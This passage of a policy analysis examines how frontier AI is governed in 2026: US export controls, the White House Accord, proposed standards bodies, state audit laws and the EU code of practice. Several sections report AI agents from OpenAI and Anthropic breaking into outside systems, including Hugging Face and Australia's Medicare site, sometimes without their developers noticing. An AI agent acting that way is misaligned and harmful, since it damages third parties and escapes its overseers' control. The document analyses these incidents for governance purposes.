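Review before release was still voluntary in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced on 10 November by one Democrat and one Republican, that would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could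 go ahead with the release, a protection companies lacked in June, when Lutnick set no deadline for his decision.

A developer can therefore still legally skip the review. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. Every leading American developer has foreign customers and foreign staff, so the threat applies to all of them. This makes the review less voluntary in practice than it is in law, though the public cannot tell how much less because the framework is secret.

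### A takeover or a short intervention?

Mueller's Internet Governance Project (2026) blames the government's behaviour on two incompatible stories about AI. In one, AI could become uncontrollable, so governments should slow it down and check each model. In the other, America is racing China and should remove every obstacle. The group argues that Trump's executive order tried to satisfy both, and that Commerce then did "exactly what the EO promised not to do". It also criticises the lack of written standards and of any way to appeal.

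The criticism of the process is sound, but the order promised less than the group suggests, because it left existing export powers alone. The two accounts are also more compatible than the group claims. A government that wants to beat China has reason both to let American companies build powerful models quickly and to keep foreigners from using them. Commerce's letter fits that policy fairly well. The shutdown of American users, which Commerce may not have expected, fits it less well.

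The powers moved quickly in June and moved most of the way back.

| Power | April to early June 2026 | 12 to 30 June | Since July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Developers | Commerce, in letters to one company | Developers, with a secret voluntary framework |
| Who tests | Developers, with government institutes and outside evaluators | The same bodies, with Commerce judging the risk | The same bodies, with a larger role for the NSA |
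| Who can block | Developers | Commerce | Developers, though Commerce claims the power to step in |
| Who hears appeals | Nobody | Commerce itself, or federal courts | Federal courts, if Commerce acts again |

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written soon after the letter, concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. Four months later, after the controls had ended, Conner made a similar claim, describing a "de facto" licensing system. Supporters of this view can point to the request to OpenAI, Kessler's warning and the government's continued influence over Mythos's foreign users.

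The case that the intervention was short-lived is stronger when it comes to who decides on ordinary releases. Commerce dropped its licence requirement, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 without formal approval, and Anthropic has kept selling new versions of Fable. No later letter of this kind has become public, although Commerce sends such letters privately. When euro-area governments wanted lasting control over banks, they gave the ECB legal powers and staff, and gave banks a way to appeal. The Trump administration had set up nothing comparable for AI developers by mid-November, though the episode had prompted proposals for a more permanent system.

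Commerce stopped using its export-control power once officials decided that the danger had passed, as it should in responding to an emergency. It has this power because American developers serve the world from computers under American jurisdiction, and will keep it until they stop doing so or a court rules against it. The June controls are better described as a short intervention that left a credible threat that Commerce would use the power again.

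The threat of export controls may not produce the cooperation the government wants, because Anthropic worked with officials before the launch and still faced controls. Published criteria would make the threat more useful, since developers would know how to avoid triggering the controls. The criteria would also make it harder for Commerce to restrict a model on one company's complaint while leaving similar models unrestricted.

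## The White House Accord, the proposed standards body and the state audit laws

The June shutdown persuaded most leading developers to ask for a more predictable system. Between July and December 2026, companies, the White House, state governments and members of Congress proposed designs that differed mainly on who would test models and whether anyone could stop one. By early December the federal government had adopted only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord of 29 September, while several states had passed binding laws.

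### Competing designs

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, which its members fund and the SEC supervises. AI companies would pay for the new body and the US government would back it. It would test frontier models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risky behaviour by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

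Under Hassabis's timetable, as quoted by TechCentral, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and universities would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point.

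A company could ignore the body during the voluntary stage. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. The compulsory stage would probably need an act of Congress. Even then, Commerce would keep its export-control powers, so a developer whose model passed every test could still receive a letter like Lutnick's, though published test results would make such a letter harder to justify.

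In his June essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would examine each powerful model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

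The bill Anthropic later drafted for Congress is narrower than this comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before its plane can carry passengers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington to halt it. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Under such a law, Lutnick would presumably have had to show a judge his evidence before restricting Fable.

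Other developers wanted less. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies. Google's policy paper names the FINRA-style body the Federal AI Regulation Organization, but would let developers certify their own models before a significantly more capable release, which is less strict than the test Hassabis described. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body, but does not say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. Microsoft's fullest statement dates from 2023, when it proposed that a new regulator license both advanced models and the data centres that train them.

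Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. It offers to give officials partly trained models and help from its technical staff during training. Officials would learn about a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, but Meta does not propose letting them delay it.

Other proposals would give the work to competing private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy supervision from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, proposed a voluntary version that year, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over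 harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

Private regulators could hire specialists and revise tests faster than a government agency. But if developers can choose among them, the regulator with the least demanding requirements may attract the most business. Ball answered that the government could withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, which would also end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators, as long as the government had enough experts to identify them. However, the scheme is attractive partly because the government has too few such experts.

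### The summer's incidents and the Accord

In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Australia's prime minister later revealed that another OpenAI agent had broken into the website of Medicare, the country's public health system, in June. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed Commerce Department and SEC websites without the company noticing. On 20 September, weeks after announcing new safeguards, OpenAI admitted another intrusion. That month Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and some members of Congress proposed pausing advanced development altogether.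 Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, thinks the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch at the White House, but his company did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

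1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

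The Accord covers training as well as release, which is a useful response to the summer's incidents. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no single testing method, so two auditors could approve safeguards of very different quality. The auditor reports to the board, and no public authority has a right to see the report, whereas in 2023 the companies had at least promised to share information about risks with governments. The board committee may also lack independence in practice. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who check the company's safety work depend on him for their seats.

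The agreement creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for companies that broke it but did not specify them. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive promises, though the best evidence might be in a report that only the board had read. The agreement says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

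The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The Accord cannot protect such cooperation from antitrust claims, though a law could.

Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been designing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI since July and planned to launch it by early 2027. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to create it without the government. If they did, it would lack the public overseer that makes FINRA effective and would look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. At the beginning of October, nobody had said whether the Accord would absorb it.

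### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after signing the Accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN (2026).

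Trump told the group to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. The group will consult companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Eastern Eye, it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

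The announcement gave the group no power to test or block models, but its members have considerable powers in their own jobs. Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests the White House still sees AI largely as a matter of national security. Civil society groups can give their views but have no seat.

### Why September ended differently from June

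In June officials cut off two models because of a risk they never fully explained. In September, after AI agents broke into real organisations' computers, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". This fits poorly with the theory that crises centralise power, since the more visible emergency produced the weaker response.

The available legal tools explain part of the difference. Export law gave Commerce an arguable basis for keeping Fable from foreign intelligence services. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own tests, so blocking a release would not have prevented it, and no federal law clearly allowed an official to stop the tests. But Commerce had already stretched export law in June, and OpenAI also has foreign customers, so a determined Lutnick could have sent the company a similar letter.

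The administration's priorities probably mattered more. CNN reports that Trump has made clear that outpacing China and keeping the economic gains from AI come before public concerns about the technology. America's lead shrinks if a Chinese spy uses an American model, which export controls can help prevent, but it may also shrink if an American company slows down to supervise its agents. The same goal could therefore produce a harsh order in the first case and a friendly agreement in the second. Officials treated June's problem as a foreign threat and September's more like a product fault, even though the product had got into the government's own websites.

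Politics may also have played a part. The company that suffered in June was already fighting the administration in court, while the best-known incidents of the summer involved OpenAI. But the White House had also pressed OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and it invited Amodei, among others, to sign the Accord. Another possible explanation is that the industry had a plan to offer by September, but not in June. Two episodes are too few to tell these explanations apart. A better test would be an incident in which foreign spies exploited a model from a company the White House liked.

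The Accord also does not fit the simplest account of the shadow of hierarchy, because the threat of legislation came from state governments and Congress, not from Trump. The signatories wanted different things, too. Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding federal rules, whereas Meta had more reason to hope the Accord would make them unnecessary.

### What the states require

California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency to check AI systems for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible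 for the same matter at the audited company within the past 12 months, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. The other law, SB 813, adds an optional higher tier of "independent verification organizations" with credentials from the state.

Neither law requires developers to be audited, but a developer may want an audit because it can reduce the developer's liability if its AI causes harm. This is a weaker form of Ball's bargain. The developer will presumably hire and pay the auditor, so part of the conflict of interest found in financial auditing remains.

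Under the version of SB 813 that an Assembly committee considered in July, a seven-member commission would write the audit standards. Two members would come from AI businesses, one large and one small. The others would be an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. This arrangement was closer to multi-stakeholder governance than anything in the Accord, where only companies set the standards.

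The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because they could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules. OpenAI supported the bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI hopes that similar state laws will lead to a national standard.

Under Illinois's SB 315, independent auditors must check developers' compliance every year from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Mondaq describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. A developer that operates in both states could therefore face a stronger audit system than either state has created alone.

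New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The state can fine developers that break the law but can't shut down a model. California also had no power to shut one down, and auditors in Illinois will be able to report a breach but not order a developer to stop.

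The White House has sometimes opposed such laws before they passed. In February it wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia won a state Senate seat from a sitting Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

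### California's proposals and the new Congress

On 18 September, Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines in that month's laws by about a year and asked a group of experts, including Hadfield, how to strengthen the laws. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting Government Operations Agency report, which Newsom released on 18 November.

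The report recommends that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their full findings. The report also recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

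The boldest proposal is an emergency shutdown power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate. Lutnick's June letter also took effect immediately, but without a published standard of evidence or a duty to choose the least restrictive measure.

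These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to approve them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who as attorney general pressed ICANN to block the sale of .org, has promised to start work on them with the legislature in January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the states the best hope for fast action.

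Congress could go further than California in regulating AI, or it could block the state's efforts. The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. It would require developers to manage and report risks and have independent audits, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or use inside the company in an emergency, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power covers internal use, it could apply to a model that escaped during testing.

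The original bill would also have barred states from imposing their own rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would override only weaker state laws and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

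The midterm elections on 3 November helped Trahan's side. From January Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and in one exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. But overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks they could probably get the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster, but not enough to override a veto.

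Congress can still act without passing a major AI law. Committees can make executives testify under oath, and Democrats have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose incidents. Legislators can also attach smaller measures to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI, the federal testing centre, this way. The funding could change who tests models well before Congress agrees on who may block them.

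### Who would hold the four powers

The table compares the Accord and California's September laws, which governments have adopted, with four of the proposals.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who tests | Who can block | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The companies | Companies, and auditors they choose | The company | Nobody |
| California's September laws | The state | Registered auditors, if a company wants an audit | The company | Companies have no shutdown order to appeal |
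| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress | Developers and registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Higher federal courts |
| California's November proposals | The state | Licensed verification organisations | The state | The courts, after the order takes effect |
| Original FRONTIER Act | Congress | Developers and independent auditors | The Commerce Secretary | Federal courts |

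Both adopted arrangements leave the company in charge of its models, but under all four proposals someone outside the company could eventually stop a model. Most of the proposals also keep private testers, as one would expect if governments depend on outside expertise more for testing models than for banning them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Görgen accuses the planned Standards Authority of this, as it would define how companies report incidents even though OpenAI had been slow to report its own. Wheeler warns that a process limited to companies solves their problems and gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Smaller laboratories have a related complaint about the White House, which discussed its unpublished framework for frontier models with leading developers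 in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Critics also worry about the independence of the groups that are supposed to watch the companies. In November a varied group of public figures signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". One of them, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, said that many safety groups privately agreed but felt unable to sign because they feared losing relationships or funding. His account is hard to verify because he did not name the groups. If he is right, civil society is a weaker check on the companies than its presence at meetings suggests.

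The companies' defenders can reply that officials need help from the people who build the models to write sensible tests. Companies trying to escape regulation would also be unlikely to ask for binding rules on themselves. Hassabis would exempt start-ups. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's bill covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic has also suggested assigning evaluators to developers at random, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient one.

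Exempting small firms answers well the charge that the leading companies want to shut out competitors, but it does little to answer the charge that they want weak rules. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage near the level at which the government could ask a judge to act, although a smaller incident could still reveal a larger risk. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a developer from an arbitrary order, but it would also give a rich company time to fight a justified one. California would put the order first and the hearing afterwards, which is riskier for companies but safer for the public if the danger is real.

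Who chooses the auditor is a better guide to the risk of regulatory capture than who proposed the rules. By that measure, the Accord is the most exposed of these arrangements, because companies write the standards, choose the auditors and receive the reports. Assigning auditors at random would end the companies' choice of auditor, and California's plan to send the full findings to a regulator would end their control over who sees them.

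## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Most of the American proposals would put a public authority above arrangements that companies had already made, whereas the European Union started with a public enforcer. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, placed binding duties on developers and made the European Commission responsible for enforcing them, although the Commission could not use its main powers until 2 August 2026. The Act also called for a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers could carry out those duties. More than a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in drafting the code.

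### What the law requires and what the code adds

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, a wider group than frontier models. A developer that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of open models can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

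The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It presumes that any model trained using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs to this group. Developers must test these models for weaknesses and misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber-attacks, with no exemption for open models.

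The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Lawmakers added general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT appeared, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the usual process for writing technical standards did not suit the short timetable. France, Germany and Italy had wanted to leave the most powerful models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a contradictory proposal from which the code of practice seems to have developed.

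The first two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. These developers must have a safety framework of the kind Anthropic introduced in 2023, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They must also send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

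A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The AI Office focuses on whether they keep their commitments, and the Commission can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

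Lawyers have disagreed about how much legal protection signing the code gives. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written while the code was being drafted, predicted that signatories would be presumed to be obeying the law. But the final code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories can withdraw at any time but would still have to obey the Act.

### Who had the drafters' attention

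The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. They were unpaid, and most came from computer science or AI governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, held online on 30 September 2024. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The chairs produced drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on 10 July 2025, two months late.

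Participants did not vote. European standards bodies normally look for consensus, but the chairs could adopt a rule that most participants disliked.

Developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Other participants could ask for individual meetings but mostly met the chairs in large plenary sessions, where few people had time to speak. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, drew on interviews and lobbying documents to conclude that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. Organisations representing authors, musicians and publishers complained that the final texts ignored their main concerns despite months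 of participation.

The industry had the opposite complaint. Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, argued that developers needed better representation. *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, put industry at roughly 20 percent of participants and warned that a code written against the companies' wishes would have no legitimacy.

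Both complaints can be true, because the number of participants is a poor measure of influence. A handful of developers talking to the drafters may affect a text more than several hundred campaigners listening to an online meeting. There was a reason to hear developers separately, since they knew the models best and only they could sign the code. The Act provides for them to take part in drawing up a code and for everyone else to "support the process". But unequal access does not show which changes the companies obtained. The chairs had to promise not to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so researchers have to rely mainly on the published drafts, leaked papers and interviews.

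### How the rule on outside testing changed

One of the longest arguments was over whether a developer must let outsiders test a model before release. The first draft asked developers of models with systemic risk to arrange enough independent expert testing before deployment. Companies objected that the testing was burdensome and that the Act did not require it.

The second draft added a decision tree that, according to CSIS, limited outside assessment to residual cases. The draft also made clear that an assessment would not amount to a "de facto preapproval". CCIA still complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the draft had revived mandatory third-party assessment, which lawmakers had rejected when negotiating the Act. Amodei and groups worried about catastrophic risks thought outside assessment should be compulsory.

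The final code again required outside testing by default, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and cannot find qualified evaluators. The developer chooses the evaluators, so the conflict of interest found in the White House Accord remains.

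Companies won a large concession in December 2024 but lost part of it by the following July, so they did not steadily weaken the text. Elsewhere, the second draft softened its language but asked developers to review their safety frameworks every six months instead of every year. *Regulating AI Agents* nevertheless finds that industry significantly shaped the code and kept considerable discretion over how to comply. For example, the second exception lets a developer release a model without evaluators when there is a shortage of them.

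### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)), so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories.

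The law already existed when companies signed the code, so they could not have hoped to prevent it by signing. The code offered them the more predictable of two ways to comply. They had a different reason to help write it, because the Commission could impose common rules of its own, which might have been stricter, if nobody produced an adequate code by August 2025. This shadow of hierarchy was more credible than the one behind the White House promises of 2023, since the Commission needed no new legislation to carry out the threat.

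### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

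The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) emphasises. A developer must notify the AI Office of a model with systemic risk but does not have to wait for approval, so this is not a licensing power. The Commission also cannot prevent a release in the United States, whereas Commerce's letter in June led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. But a published law sets out what the Commission may do, and both European and foreign developers can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

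The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material and had not joined informal talks with the office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the AI Office could still question them even though they had stayed out of the code.

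In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office asked the two companies more specifically how many such incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This exposes a gap in the code's five-day deadline, which starts only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

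Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these attacks. Its duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, while the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her reading fits a law meant to prevent systemic risks, because a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it. A court might still hesitate to apply the Act to a model that its developer tested in the United States and never offered to Europeans.

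Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. The Act requires testing, but the explicit rule about using outside experts comes from the code, which allows exceptions. If the Commission enforces the Act as she described it, a voluntary commitment that the industry resisted could become an obligation for Meta as well.

By early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company under the AI Act, or any fine or restriction on a general-purpose model. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, though Commerce went from a voluntary scheme to a shutdown in ten days.

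### The duties that the EU postponed

As the Commission began to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the EU delayed the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and gave high-risk systems built into regulated products until 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

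One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would need. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission had originally proposed to tie the delay to the standards' readiness, and that the proposal did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The standards bodies work by consensus, while the chairs of the code could settle disagreements themselves and finished in under a year. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the unfinished standards gave them a good argument, which developers of general-purpose models lacked once the code was ready.

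The Omnibus made the law stricter in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Network or hierarchy?

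The role of most of the 1,400 participants was to comment on the text, and no participant could block a rule. The AI Office chose the authors, organised the meetings and, with a board of national representatives, decided whether the finished code was adequate.

The leading developers had influence over the code because they could refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and a code that none of them signed would have embarrassed the Commission and had little practical use. The Commission did not fully control the chairs, who sometimes wrote rules it disliked. The other large developers signed within about three weeks of publication, so the final text probably already reflected what they would accept. Virkkunen promoted it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The drafting was in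 effect a negotiation between the chairs, the Commission and a small group of developers, alongside a much larger consultation.

That negotiation ended when the text was finished, and the developers have no comparable influence over enforcement. They discuss how to apply the code in a Signatory Taskforce, but the AI Office chairs it. Overall, the arrangement is closer to a hierarchy that consults than to a network that a hierarchy sustains. The detailed rules leave the most room for bargaining.

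| Power | Who holds it in law | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | EU lawmakers, with details in a code that developers may sign | 21 companies had signed in full and xAI in part |
| Who tests | Developers and the evaluators they choose, and the Commission if it wishes | The Commission had asked questions but announced no evaluation of its own |
| Who can block | Developers anywhere, and the Commission within the EU | The Commission had blocked no general-purpose model |
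| Who hears appeals | The EU courts | The Commission had taken no such decision to appeal against |

Unlike the EU's earlier regulatory networks, this one gives national authorities almost no part in supervising general-purpose models, so the Commission needs enough specialists of its own. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The law lets the Commission bring in independent experts to evaluate models, and a scientific panel of 60 advises it, so private expertise is likely to keep some role under the Commission's control.

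Political pressure may limit the Commission more than a shortage of staff does. The American government wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code, and Chatham House, a British think tank, considers the code vulnerable to such pressure because it is contested and non-binding. The Act that the code supports is binding, but the Commission decides when to enforce it. Nearly all the developers with the most capable models are American, and an order to withdraw one of their models would hurt European customers and anger the American government.

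## International coordination among summits, safety institutes and the United Nations

The European Commission's powers over AI models end at the EU's borders, and most countries have no frontier developer of their own to regulate. Since November 2023 governments have therefore tried to coordinate by holding four AI summits, linking their testing institutes, creating a scientific panel at the United Nations and opening talks between the United States and China. By early December 2026 states were bargaining with one another more than before, but they had not created an authority above themselves, and none of these arrangements could order a company to stop anything.

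### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Only governments signed. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the companies, academics and civil society groups at these summits as guests with ad hoc roles.

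Some participants at the Bletchley summit had more influence than others. Leading developers and some of the governments present agreed on a plan for public institutes to help test new models. More than a hundred organisations and campaigners complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people AI would affect most.

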